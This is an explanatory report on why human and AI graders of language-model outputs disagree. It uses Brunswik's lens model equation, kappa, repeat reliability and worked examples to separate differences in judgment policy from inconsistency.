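# Separating knowledge from inconsistency in human and AI graders of model outputs

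## Why do two graders of the same answer disagree?

People who build and study language models rely on paid annotators, subject experts and, in many cases now, other language models to judge how good the models' outputs are. A *grader* is a person or AI model that scores or compares these outputs, and an *AI judge* is a language model that does so. Graders often disagree with each other and with the standard they are meant to apply. The lens model, a method from the psychology of judgment, separates two reasons for this. Graders may weigh what they see differently, or they may apply their own weights inconsistently.

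Suppose a user asks a chatbot to convert 350 degrees Fahrenheit to Celsius. One response is long and polished. It explains the two scales, works through the conversion in steps and adds a tip about fan ovens, but it doesn't subtract 32 and so gives 194 °C. The other response is "About 177 °C", which is right. Two responses to one prompt, with a verdict on which is better, are a *preference pair*. When two graders compare these responses, Ana picks the short one and Ben picks the long one.

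Two graders may disagree because they want different things from an answer. Psychologists of judgment use the word *cue* for any feature that can inform a verdict, such as correctness, length or tone, and *judgment policy* for the stable way in which a grader turns cues into verdicts. Researchers usually estimate a policy by regression, fitting a formula that predicts the verdicts from the cues. A cue's regression weight is how much the prediction changes when that cue rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Suppose the longer of two answers is two points ahead on polish and one point behind on correctness. If Ana's weights are 1 for polish and 3 for correctness, the longer answer's net score is (2 × 1) − (1 × 3) = −1, and she rejects it. If Ben's weights are both 1, its net score is (2 × 1) − (1 × 1) = +1, and he prefers it. Because their policies are stable, each would make the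 same choice again next week.

But Ana and Ben could disagree in the same way even if they had the same weights. Ben's sum would then also be −1, which is close enough to zero that a small lapse of attention could change his verdict. He might well pick the short answer tomorrow. This variation in one grader's verdicts on the same item under the same conditions is called *inconsistency*. One verdict from each grader isn't enough to tell whether they disagree because of different weights or inconsistency.

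*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked AI judges which of two responses was better overall and, separately, which had more of various single attributes. For one pair of home-workout answers, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better overall. Yet all 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 that judged insightfulness consistently found the first more insightful. The judges ranked the answers differently even though they agreed about at least these two attributes.

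To measure how often a judge contradicts itself, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority verdict on that pair. Yagubyan chose closely matched pairs and shuffled the order of the responses between trials, so the figure is probably too high for ordinary material, and some of the variation may come from the order. The rate also differs widely between models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped fewer than 0.25% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%.

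People also grade inconsistently. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label the same texts twice, two weeks apart, in tasks such as spotting offensive language. The texts were hard cases that had divided earlier annotators. On these, workers repeated their own earlier label 74.2% of the time, only slightly more often than two different workers gave the same label (66.7%).

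### Who grades, and what the verdicts are for

Human annotators' choices affect language models most directly through *reward models*. A reward model learns from many preference pairs to score any response, with higher scores for the kind of response that graders chose. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. If many annotators share Ben's weights, the reward model will give polished responses higher scores, and the language model will learn to produce them.

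AI judges do the same job and several others. Yagubyan lists ranking outputs, training reward models and filling public leaderboards, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calls AI judging the dominant way of evaluating language models. Sometimes a whole training set depends on one judge. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, was the primary judge of 2,400 candidate responses, and the researchers built their preference pairs from its labels. They then had three other AI judges label everything again. The preferred response stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and reversed in 1.2%; the remainder presumably lost a clear winner. This suggests that the choice of judge made little difference, though all four judges may share a mistaken policy.

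To check an AI judge, researchers compare it with a *reference standard*, the verdicts or outcomes that a grader is supposed to match. For open-ended answers, the standard is usually a set of human verdicts. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) calls human preference an important reference for validating automated evaluators and cites Chatbot Arena, which collects people's votes between two models' answers on a large scale. Human verdicts are themselves inconsistent, so even a judge with exactly the right weights won't fully agree with them.

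### What percent agreement and kappa leave out

Checking one grader against another nearly always produces an agreement figure. The simplest is percent agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. In 13 health studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed, AI judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of items, with a median of 83%.

Percent agreement flatters graders who would often coincide by luck. Two people who toss coins will agree on half of all two-way comparisons. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

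$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two figures can lie far apart. Norman and colleagues tested 21 AI judges on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with expert human verdicts, and found that "85% agreement" there goes with a kappa of about 0.48. (Chance between two equally common verdicts would only bring 85% down to 0.70. The raw figure also left out the pairs that people had called ties, which probably explains much of the rest.)

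Kappa measures how much two graders agree better than percent agreement does, but it doesn't show why they disagree. Suppose Ana and Ben grade 100 preference pairs, each picks the first-listed response half the time, and they agree on 80 pairs. Percent agreement is 80% and kappa is 0.6. Either of two causes could produce these figures. In 20 of the pairs, one response might be more polished and the other more correct, with Ana always choosing the more correct one and Ben the more polished one. Or both might always judge by correctness, but each slips at random on about 11 pairs in 100. They would then disagree whenever exactly one of them slips, which happens on about 20 pairs (2 × 0.11 × 0.89 ≈ 0.20).

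A second round of grading would distinguish the two stories. Ana and Ben would each repeat all 100 of their verdicts under the first story, but only about 80 under the second, no more often than they agree with each other. Researchers rarely run a second round with human annotators. Abercrombie and colleagues searched the main archive of computational linguistics, which holds more than 80,000 papers, and found 56 that reported how consistently annotators repeated their own labels.

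Well before AI judges existed, *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* pointed out that most reliability measures do not distinguish systematic from random disagreement, and proposed a separate measure for each. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta explained why the distinction matters in practice. A learning algorithm can largely ignore random disagreement in its training labels, but it will learn patterned disagreement as if it were part of the task, and no overall reliability score shows which kind a dataset contains.

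A recent case has numbers close to the invented ones above. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a human annotator checked an AI judge's labels on 521 fields of bibliographic entries. The two agreed on 80.4%, with a kappa of 0.67. Most of the disagreement came from two rules rather than from erratic judging. The human counted a partial match when an entry had a related but different type, or when it carried the identifier of a preprint instead of the published version. The judge tended to count both as errors. Kappa rose to 0.84 when those two kinds of field were excluded. Taking a majority vote over ten runs of the judge would have done very little to reduce this disagreement, but a clearer instruction might have removed it.

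A grader can also be consistent and still give weight to the wrong things. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that almost always repeated their verdicts but chose the response in one of the two positions in well over 60% of comparisons, even though every pair was shown in both orders. Ben's preference for longer answers may not be typical of current AI judges. Across all 21 judges in the same study, the difference in length between two responses had almost no correlation with the verdict.

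### Where the lens model comes from

The method began in research on vision. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who worked in Vienna and later in Berkeley, studied how people judge properties such as size and distance, which they cannot perceive directly and must infer from cues, none of them fully dependable. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, credit the original comparison with a lens to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider. In the diagram Brunswik based on it, the object is on the left and the person's judgment is on the right. Lines fan out from the object to a column of cues and converge again on the judgment, like rays passing through a lens. Brunswik made the layout symmetrical so that researchers could study in the same terms how the cues relate to the truth and how the person uses them.

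Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, extended the model beyond perception in 1955. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe the two studies he drew on. In one, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a clinician's estimates and the patients' scores on an IQ test was 0.47. (A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one.) The analysis then fitted one regression to the IQ scores and one to each clinician's estimates, all on the same four cues, and compared the weights. Some clinicians relied on cues that had no bearing on IQ, and others neglected cues that did.

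The other study is closer to the case of Ana and Ben. Clinicians judged how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia, and no record of the true outcome was available. Hammond showed that one could still compare a model fitted to a medic's judgments with one fitted to a psychologist's. Two graders of a chatbot's answer often have no answer key either.

In 1965 Hammond extended the model to conflict between people, proposing that two parties can disagree about a judgment simply because they use information differently, without bad faith or conflicting interests. In 1972 Hammond and Summers drew the distinction this report relies on. They argued that doing well at a judgment task involves both acquiring knowledge of the task and keeping *cognitive control* over how one uses it. The lens model equation has a separate term for each.

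Hammond and other colleagues refined the second idea in 1975. They kept "control" for how closely a person's judgments follow the best-fitting model of that person, and used "consistency" for how closely the person's repeated judgments of identical cases match. For example, if Ben rewards polish only when the question is about cooking, and the fitted model cannot represent that rule, he will appear to lack control even though he judges identical cases the same way every time.

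In this literature, "knowledge" means how closely a grader's policy matches the policy that best predicts the standard, not how many facts the grader knows. A chemist who can spot every error in a chemistry answer may score low if they give brevity more weight than that policy does, while a layperson who happens to rely on the right cues may score high. When two graders are compared with each other rather than with a standard, the same number measures only how similar their policies are, and neither grader is necessarily wrong.

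Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) make this last point in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory* against Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, whose book *Noise* treats stable differences between judges as a form of unwanted variability. They reply that such differences often reflect "the grounds for honest differences of opinion". How often this is true depends on the question. Hardly anyone would defend Ben's choice of 194 °C, but the judges who disagreed about the workout answers may have had different, reasonable priorities.

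### Differences in level and in perception

Two graders can also disagree because one scores everything higher than the other. If Ana gives three answers 5, 7 and 9 and Ben gives them 3, 5 and 7, their scores correlate perfectly even though Ben always scores two points lower. Doherty and colleagues note that the basic lens model equation misses this *level difference* because it is built from correlations. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the average score of three AI judges correlated at 0.78 with the average score of three people. The judges still scored about 0.3 points lower than the people did in the two better-resourced groups of languages, but no lower in the least-resourced group.

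Kappa is affected by a difference in how harsh two graders are, but it doesn't separate that difference from other sources of disagreement. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) describes an AI judge that was too lenient, with a false positive rate of 0.43. Adding one sentence to ask for conservative judgments raised its kappa with the human majority from 0.40 to 0.48. When graders compare two responses directly, general harshness cancels out because it lowers both, but graders can still differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), graders compared a newly trained model with its base version. The majority of AI judges declared a tie in 23.3% of cases, and the majority of human annotators did so in roughly 40%, though both groups favoured the trained model.

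The remaining source of disagreement is *cue perception*, a grader's reading of how much of a cue a response has, which comes before any weighing. Ben may not have noticed that the arithmetic is wrong. If he has Ana's exact weights but sees no difference in correctness, his sum is +2 and he prefers the long answer. He would probably miss the error again next week, so to an observer this looks just like a stable difference in weights.

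Cao and colleagues found that when two AI judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, where random answers would give about 50%. Agreement was only 66.0% for correctness of the final answer and 64.2% for factual accuracy. Correctness should settle the temperature question, but it is among the attributes on which judges agree least. If we took correctness from an answer key and fitted Ben's weights to that, we would conclude that he cares little about it. Urging him to care more would not help, because his mistake was failing to check the sum.

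## How does the lens model equation split agreement?

The lens model equation writes the correlation between two graders' scores as the agreement explained by the cues a researcher has measured plus the agreement those cues leave unexplained. Hursch, Hammond and Hursch published a version in 1964, and Ledyard Tucker recast it the same year in the form researchers still use. Kaufmann and colleagues call it a powerful method, though less common than fitting a judge's weights alone.

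### From two regressions to one equation

Suppose Ana and Ben each score the same 200 responses from 1 to 10, and a researcher has measured the same cues in every response, say polish and correctness. (For preference pairs, the cues are the differences between the two responses, and the score is how strongly the grader prefers one of them.) The researcher fits one regression to Ana's scores, $Y_1$, and another to Ben's, $Y_2$. Each score then consists of a prediction, which is a constant plus the weighted sum of the cues, and a *residual*, which is whatever the prediction missed:

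$$Y_1 = \hat{Y}_1 + E_1, \qquad Y_2 = \hat{Y}_2 + E_2$$

If Ana gives a response 8 and her fitted policy predicts 7.2, the residual is 0.8.

The next step uses covariance, which measures how far two sets of numbers rise and fall together in their own units. (Dividing a covariance by both standard deviations, the typical distances from the mean, turns it into a correlation.) Since each score is a sum of two parts, the covariance of the scores is a sum of four covariances:

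$$\text{cov}(Y_1,Y_2) = \text{cov}(\hat{Y}_1,\hat{Y}_2) + \text{cov}(\hat{Y}_1,E_2) + \text{cov}(E_1,\hat{Y}_2) + \text{cov}(E_1,E_2)$$

The two middle terms, which pair one grader's predictions with the other's residuals, are zero. Ordinary regression picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared residuals. If Ben's residuals tended to rise with polish, a slightly larger weight on polish would reduce that sum, so his weights would not be the best ones. At the best fit, his residuals are therefore uncorrelated with every cue. Ana's predictions are only a weighted sum of those same cues, so his residuals are uncorrelated with her predictions too. The same argument with the names swapped shows that the other cross term is zero.

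What remains is to turn covariances into correlations. The *policy fit*, $R_1$, is the correlation between Ana's scores and the predictions of her fitted policy. A prediction and its residual don't correlate, so their variances (squared standard deviations) add up to the variance of her scores. A share $R_1^2$ of that variance belongs to the predictions and $1-R_1^2$ to the residuals. The *policy match*, $G$, is the correlation between Ana's predictions and Ben's, and the *unmodelled agreement*, $C$, is the correlation between their residuals. Dividing by the standard deviations of both sets of scores gives the equation, with $r_A$ for the agreement between the graders:

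$$r_A = G R_1 R_2 + C\sqrt{1-R_1^2}\sqrt{1-R_2^2}$$

This split is arithmetic and holds exactly for any two sets of scores, whether or not the graders add up cues in their heads. It requires both regressions to use the same cues. If only Ana's regression included formatting, Ben's residuals could correlate with her predictions, and the equation would again need a cross term. Stewart (1976), in *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation*, extended the method to judges whose models use different cues. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* sets out the logistic version for yes/no verdicts, which also keeps the cross terms.

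### What the policy match measures

G compares the scores that two policies would produce, so it depends on the responses as well as on the weights. Ana's weights were 1 for polish and 3 for correctness, and Ben's were both 1. If the two cues vary equally and have no correlation across the responses, then

$$G = \frac{(1 \times 1) + (3 \times 1)}{\sqrt{1^2+3^2}\,\sqrt{1^2+1^2}} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.89$$

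That is a high match for two people who picked opposite winners in the temperature question. But in that question the more polished response was the less correct one, and most pairs in a mixed collection aren't like that. Even if neither grader changes their mind about anything, G rises to 0.96 when polished responses also tend to be correct, with a correlation of 0.5 between the cues, and falls to 0.76 when the correlation is −0.5.

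Experiments with people show a similar effect. Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, describe 1975 work by the psychologist Berndt Brehmer in which pairs of people agreed more when the cues correlated, even though they had done less to bring their policies together. A test of whether two graders have different priorities should therefore include plenty of polished wrong answers and plain right ones.

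Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, compared the weights directly instead. They fitted one regression to an organisation's past decisions and one to a language model's decisions on the same cases, then took the *cosine similarity* of the two lists of weights. This is 1 when the weights are proportional, 0 when they are orthogonal and −1 when they are opposite. For Ana and Ben it is 0.89, however the cues correlate. Cosine similarity is therefore the better measure of whether two graders have the same priorities, while G is the better measure of whether those priorities lead to the same scores on a particular set of responses. Neither measure shows which cue is responsible for a mismatch. *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* notes that the lens model equation does not include the weights of individual cues, so researchers have to read them off the two regressions.

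### The same agreement from different causes

In a hypothetical example, two doctors grade health answers and two programmers grade code. The grades within each pair correlate at 0.54, and C is zero for both pairs.

| Pair | G | R of each grader | Agreement | Agreement if both R were 1 | Agreement if G were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Programmers | 0.95 | 0.755 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

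For the doctors, agreement is 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.95. Each of them follows their own policy closely, and following it perfectly would add only 0.06 to their agreement. To agree much more, they would have to settle what makes a good health answer. The programmers' policies already nearly match (0.95 × 0.755 × 0.755), so further discussion of the guidelines could add at most 0.03. They disagree mostly because their scores stray from the policy they share.

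The equation includes policy fit (R) twice, once for each grader, and Doherty and colleagues stress how severely this lowers agreement. Two graders with identical policies and an R of 0.80 each would correlate at only 0.64.

Weller and Barkett found a real case similar to that of the doctors. They had five language models judge whether applicants in a German credit dataset were good or bad risks, and compared the models' policies with the one behind the bank's historical ratings. The models' decisions were easy to predict from the cues. When one applicant had been approved by a model and another refused, the fitted policy ranked the approved one higher more than 90% of the time. Yet the cosine similarity between the models' weights and the bank's was between −0.25 and +0.06, and the models matched the bank's rating in only 44% to 54% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The models were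 consistently applying a different policy from the bank's. It isn't obvious that they should have adopted the bank's policy, which put weight on applicants' sex and marital status and on whether they were foreign workers.

Dhami and Olsson describe people with different policies as disagreeing *in principle*, and people who apply their policies inconsistently as disagreeing *in practice*. Either can occur without the other. In 1985, Hammond and Grassia used the term *false disagreement* for people who share a policy but reach different verdicts because they apply it inconsistently, and *false agreement* for people who have different policies but reach the same verdict.

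The same batch can contain both false disagreements and false agreements. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 preference pairs set polish against correctness, and Ana goes by correctness while Ben goes by polish. They should agree on the other 80 pairs. But if each also slips at random on 10% of all pairs, exactly one of them will slip on about 14 of those 80 (80 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9), producing 14 false disagreements. On the 20 pairs where they should disagree, a slip by just one of them will produce about 4 false agreements. A reviewer would find about 31 disagreements, nearly half of them false, and would have no reason to check the 4 false agreements.

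A false disagreement is also easy to misread. Doherty and colleagues quote Brehmer's observation that people who can't find a systematic difference in policy look for another explanation, usually the other side's motives.

Brehmer's early experiments show why it helps to track G and R separately over time. The usual procedure was to train two people to rely on different cues and then ask them to agree on new cases. Their policies became more similar, but their disagreement hardly shrank, because they abandoned their old policies faster than they adopted a common one and so became less consistent. G rose while both values of R fell. With invented figures, a G of 0.40 and both R at 0.95 give an agreement of 0.36, while a G of 0.80 and both R at 0.68 give 0.37. A team that retrained its annotators and looked only at agreement would conclude that the training had failed.

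### Checking a grader against a reference standard

To measure accuracy, researchers put a reference standard in Ben's place. The algebra doesn't change:

$$r_a = G R_s R_e + C\sqrt{1-R_s^2}\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$$

Here $r_a$ is the correlation between the grader's scores and the standard, and $R_s$ is the grader's policy fit. $R_e$ is how well the same cues predict the standard. G is now the correlation between the predictions of two models, the grader's fitted policy and the model that best predicts the standard.

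$R_e$ limits how accurate anyone can be with these cues. Suppose G is 0.80, $R_e$ is 0.70, $R_s$ is 0.90 and C is zero. The grader's accuracy is then 0.50. Perfect policy fit would raise it to 0.56, which is G × $R_e$. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) interpret this product as the accuracy we would get by replacing a judge with the formula fitted to that judge's own verdicts. Using the right weights with the same consistency as before would instead raise accuracy to 0.63. Both improvements together would raise it to 0.70, the limit set by $R_e$. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* makes the same distinction between error that imperfect cues make unavoidable and error that a judge adds by using them inconsistently.

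An accuracy figure alone does not separate the possible causes of error. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) lists a study in which three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides. Their ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived (−0.001). The slides may have held little information about survival, or the pathologists may have given weight to the wrong features.

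When the standard is a set of human verdicts, such as Ana's scores, $R_e$ is Ana's policy fit. If that fit is 0.80 and C is zero, even an AI judge that applied her exact weights with perfect consistency would correlate with her scores at only 0.80.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applied the accuracy form to language models' verdicts on text. Open-weight models judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. There were 300 messages, of which students had written 61, and the cues were 34 properties of the text, such as sentence length and the share of adjectives. These cues predicted the true author with an $R_e$ of 0.56. The figure fell to 0.40 when Laubrock tested the regression on messages that had played no part in fitting it, since a regression with 34 cues and 300 cases will pick up some accidental patterns. (The same problem inflates a grader's own R.)

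More surprisingly, G was between −0.49 and −0.61 for four of the models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. These models used the cues roughly backwards. The human messages in this collection had more long words and adjectives, but the models tended to treat these as signs of AI authorship. Another post-trained model, OLMo 2, had a G of +0.37, so not every post-trained model showed this reversal.

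When G is negative, greater consistency makes a judge less accurate. With a G of −0.60 and an $R_e$ of 0.50, a judge whose $R_s$ is 0.50 would correlate with the truth at −0.15. If that judge followed its policy perfectly, the correlation would be −0.30. Making a grader more consistent improves its accuracy only if its weights already point in roughly the right direction.

### Agreement that the cues don't explain

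So far C has been zero. Suppose two graders have a G of 0.90, an R of 0.80 each and a C of 0.30. The part of their agreement that comes from the measured cues is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.576. Since $\sqrt{1-0.80^2}$ is 0.60 for each grader, the second term is 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.108. Their total agreement is the sum of the two terms, 0.684.

The second term matters most when the fitted policies explain little. If both graders had an R of 0.95, the same C of 0.30 would add only about 0.03 to their agreement. Many researchers omit the term. Doherty and colleagues do so on the ground that it is usually small, and the 2013 meta-analysis by Kaufmann and colleagues omits it after citing an average C of 0.08. In the example just given, omitting it would mean dividing the agreement of 0.684 by 0.80 × 0.80. The resulting G of 1.07 is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

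I would be warier still of the shortcut for verdicts on text.

 Karelaia and Hogarth found an average C of 0.13 in studies where judges had to find or infer the cues for themselves, against 0.03 where the experimenter handed them the cue values. People who grade chatbot answers have to find the cues for themselves. (The gap may be smaller than it looks. Many experimental papers reported no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth counted it as zero.)

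A positive C is harder to interpret. It may reflect shared knowledge of something the researcher didn't measure. For example, Ana and Ben might both mark a response down because they notice it ignores half of the question. It may also reflect a shared bias. If both tend to prefer whichever response comes first, and position isn't among the cues, their residuals will be correlated in the same way.

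They may also share a rule that a weighted sum can't express. Suppose both give credit for polish only when the facts are right. Each regression will then predict too high a score for polished wrong answers, so both sets of residuals will be negative on the same responses. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) lists such rules, in which one cue's effect depends on another, among the reasons C can differ from zero.

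A C near zero is ambiguous too. Dhami and Olsson note that two people may each have different stable habits that the model misses. Alternatively, one of them may have hardly any unexplained variation to correlate.

Researchers can test a suspected explanation by measuring the missing cue, or combination of cues, and adding it to both regressions. If C then drops towards zero, they have probably found the source, but the drop doesn't show whether the graders were right to use it. An independent answer key helps, because a grader whose residuals correlate with those of the key must be picking up something relevant. When the standard is another person's verdict, a high C may only mean that the grader and that person share a prejudice.

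### What the equation leaves out

The equation can't register differences in level, so Stewart and Lusk (1994), in *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill*, split a *skill score* instead of a correlation. A skill score compares a forecaster's squared errors with those of someone who always forecasts the average. For a grader with scores Y and a standard S, where s stands for a standard deviation and a bar for a mean, it comes to

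$$\text{skill} = r^2 - \left(r - \frac{s_Y}{s_S}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar{Y}-\bar{S}}{s_S}\right)^2$$

The last term, *unconditional bias*, reflects the difference between the graders' average scores. If Ana's scores of 5, 7 and 9 are the standard for Ben's 3, 5 and 7, their correlation is 1, but the bias term is 1.5, so Ben's skill is −0.5. Someone who gave all three answers a 7 without reading them would have a smaller total squared error than Ben.

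The middle term is *conditional bias*, which arises when a grader spreads scores too widely or too narrowly for their accuracy. If Ben's scores correlate with the standard at 0.6 and vary as much as the standard does, the term is 0.16 and reduces his skill from 0.36 to 0.20. On average, his high scores are too high and his low scores are too low.

The other five components take the place of r. One is the match between forecaster and environment, which corresponds to G. Two more split $R_e$ into how predictable the outcome is and how faithfully the available information reflects the true situation. The remaining two split $R_s$ into the reliability of acquiring information and the reliability of processing it. Suppose Ana grades the same wrong conversion on Monday and on Friday. If she spots the error only on Monday, she is acquiring information unreliably. If she spots it both times but takes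 off two points on Monday and four on Friday, she is processing it unreliably. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know what Ana noticed each time as well as the score she gave.

This split covers unsteady reading, but not a grader who misses the same error every time. When such a grader is a person, researchers can only infer from verdicts and answers to questions whether the grader failed to notice a cue or gave it no weight. With open-weight models, they can examine internal activations. Laubrock trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read these activations, to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The probes separated the two well, while the models' own answers were mostly close to chance. The relevant information had evidently reached the models' internal states, but the models made poor use of it in their answers. Laubrock cautions that a probe shows only that information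 can be decoded, not that the model uses it.

Scholten and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The equation assumes one fixed set of weights for the whole series of judgments, but people learn and change their minds as they go. An annotator might score purely by polish for the first half of a batch, then reread the guidelines and score purely by correctness for the second half. If the two cues vary equally and don't correlate, one regression over the whole batch will give them equal weights and a policy fit of about 0.71. But the annotator applied each rule consistently, so a separate regression for each half would fit perfectly.

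## How can the two errors be told apart in verdicts on text?

In the lens model equation, a poor fit between a grader's scores and their fitted policy counts as poor control, but it can have other causes. Suppose a regression of Ana's scores on polish and correctness gives a policy fit (R) of only 0.70. She may be applying her weights inconsistently. She may also care about an unmeasured cue, follow a rule that a weighted sum can't express, or read a cue differently from whoever coded it. In any of these last three cases, she could give exactly the same scores again next week.

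This objection is stronger for text than for many of the tasks on which psychologists developed the method. In a typical laboratory task, people get a short list of cues from the experimenter and have little else to go on. A chatbot's answer comes with no such list. Laubrock measured 34 properties of short chat messages, and Cao and colleagues had AI judges compare responses on 87 attributes, but neither list is complete.

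In Laubrock's test with hotel reviews, language models that had not yet been through post-training tended to judge positive reviews genuine and negative ones fake. Whether a review was positive explained 41% to 90% of the variance in their judgments, depending on the model. A researcher who had measured length, pronouns and spatial detail, but not whether the review was positive, could easily have concluded that these models judged erratically.

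A missing cue can also distort the policy match (G). In simulations, Leipold and colleagues found that omitting cues, interactions or curved relationships can severely bias the usual estimate of G, which comes from a separate regression for each person. They recommend fitting one hierarchical model to everyone's data, so that the group's data help steady each person's estimates.

Unusual rules are probably a smaller problem than missing cues. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) summarises research by Brehmer and others, who found that linear models fit human judgments quite well and that non-linear components typically explain only a small part of the variance.

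### Judging the same items again

The best answer to the objection is to have Ana score some of the responses a second time without seeing her first scores. The correlation between the two sets is her *repeat reliability*, ρ. Her stable reactions contribute to both sets, while a lapse affects only one. If her lapses on the two occasions are unrelated and about equally large, ρ is therefore the share of the variance in her scores that is stable. Her fitted policy accounts for a share R², so the variance splits three ways:

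| Part of the variance | Formula | With R = 0.70 and ρ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled policy | R² | 49% |
| Stable but unmodelled | ρ − R² | 41% |
| Inconsistency | 1 − ρ | 10% |

Ana's policy leaves 51% of the variance unexplained, but only about a fifth of that is inconsistency. If she never lapsed, her policy fit, R, would rise only from 0.70 to 0.70/√0.90, or about 0.74. Reading R as consistency would therefore make her seem fairly erratic when most of the unexplained variance has another source.

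The 41% still combines missing cues, unusual rules and errors that Ana misreads the same way every time. A researcher who measures another relevant cue can move some of it into the modelled part, but can't reduce the 10%. No list of cues should raise R above √0.90, which is about 0.95. A regression with a higher R has probably fitted some of Ana's lapses.

Repeat reliability, ρ, is a share of variance, so it depends on which responses Ana repeats. Suppose her lapses have a variance of 1. In a mixed batch, where her stable scores have a variance of 9, ρ is 9/10. In a batch of closely matched responses, where her stable scores have a variance of 1, ρ is only 1/2, even though her lapses vary as much as before. R and ρ should therefore come from the same kind of material. Difficulty matters too, because people tend to become less consistent as the number of cues grows, according to research reviewed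 in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*

With people, the time between gradings also matters. If Ana remembers her first scores, ρ will be too high. If she waits a month and changes her mind about polish, the change will count as inconsistency.

AI judges usually start each verdict afresh, but the researcher still has to decide what to hold fixed when repeating a question. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tested AI judges of edited images. One of them, Qwen3-VL-32B, reversed 1.2% of its verdicts when asked the identical question again and 45.5% when the display order was swapped. Repeating the questions in a fixed order would count this order effect as a stable cause, whereas repeating them in a random order would count it as inconsistency and make a very steady judge seem to be guessing.

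Repeats also don't explain why a verdict changed. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) ran each setup of a GPT-4.1 judge two or three times to compare the changes a new setup caused with the changes that happened anyway. The repeats could not show whether the prompts with unstable verdicts were ambiguous or the judge was simply unstable on them. Using several graders would help. If most of them waver on the same pairs, those pairs are probably close calls, and if only one wavers, that grader is more likely the cause.

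### Correcting agreement for inconsistency

Once both graders have repeated some items, it is possible to estimate how well they would agree if neither ever lapsed. Random lapses add variance to each grader's scores but, on average, nothing to the covariance between graders. They therefore lower the correlation, and dividing by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together undoes the damage:

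$$r_{\text{steady}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}}$$

Suppose Ana's and Ben's scores correlate at 0.60, with repeat reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90. The square root of 0.80 × 0.90 is about 0.85, which is the correlation they would reach if lapses were all that separated them. Dividing 0.60 by 0.85 gives about 0.71, the correlation they would reach if neither had lapses. Removing every lapse would therefore raise their agreement by 0.11, while removing every stable difference would raise it by 0.25. Ana and Ben would gain more from discussing what makes a good answer than from concentrating harder.

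The correction requires no cues, which makes it a good first step with text. But it doesn't show what the stable difference is, and a bias that both graders share will look like agreement. The estimate can also be unstable when the reliabilities are low. An observed correlation of 0.60 with reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.55 gives a corrected correlation of 1.04, which is impossible and usually means that someone estimated ρ from too few repeats. The corrected figure also doesn't describe the scores a team actually has. If Ben's single scores are going into a training set, their correlation with Ana's is still 0.60.

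### When the verdict is a choice

Many graders pick a winner instead of giving a score. The usual policy model is then a *logistic regression*, which predicts the probability of a choice:

$$P(\text{first response wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots)}}$$

Each *d* is the first response's lead on one cue, each *w* is the weight on that cue, and *b* is any general leaning towards the first response.

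The regression can estimate the weights in this model only relative to noise. Suppose a grader adds up the weighted leads, a random disturbance shifts the total up or down, and the grader picks the first response if the result is above zero. Doubling all the weights and *b* would then change the choices in exactly the same way as halving the typical size of the disturbance.

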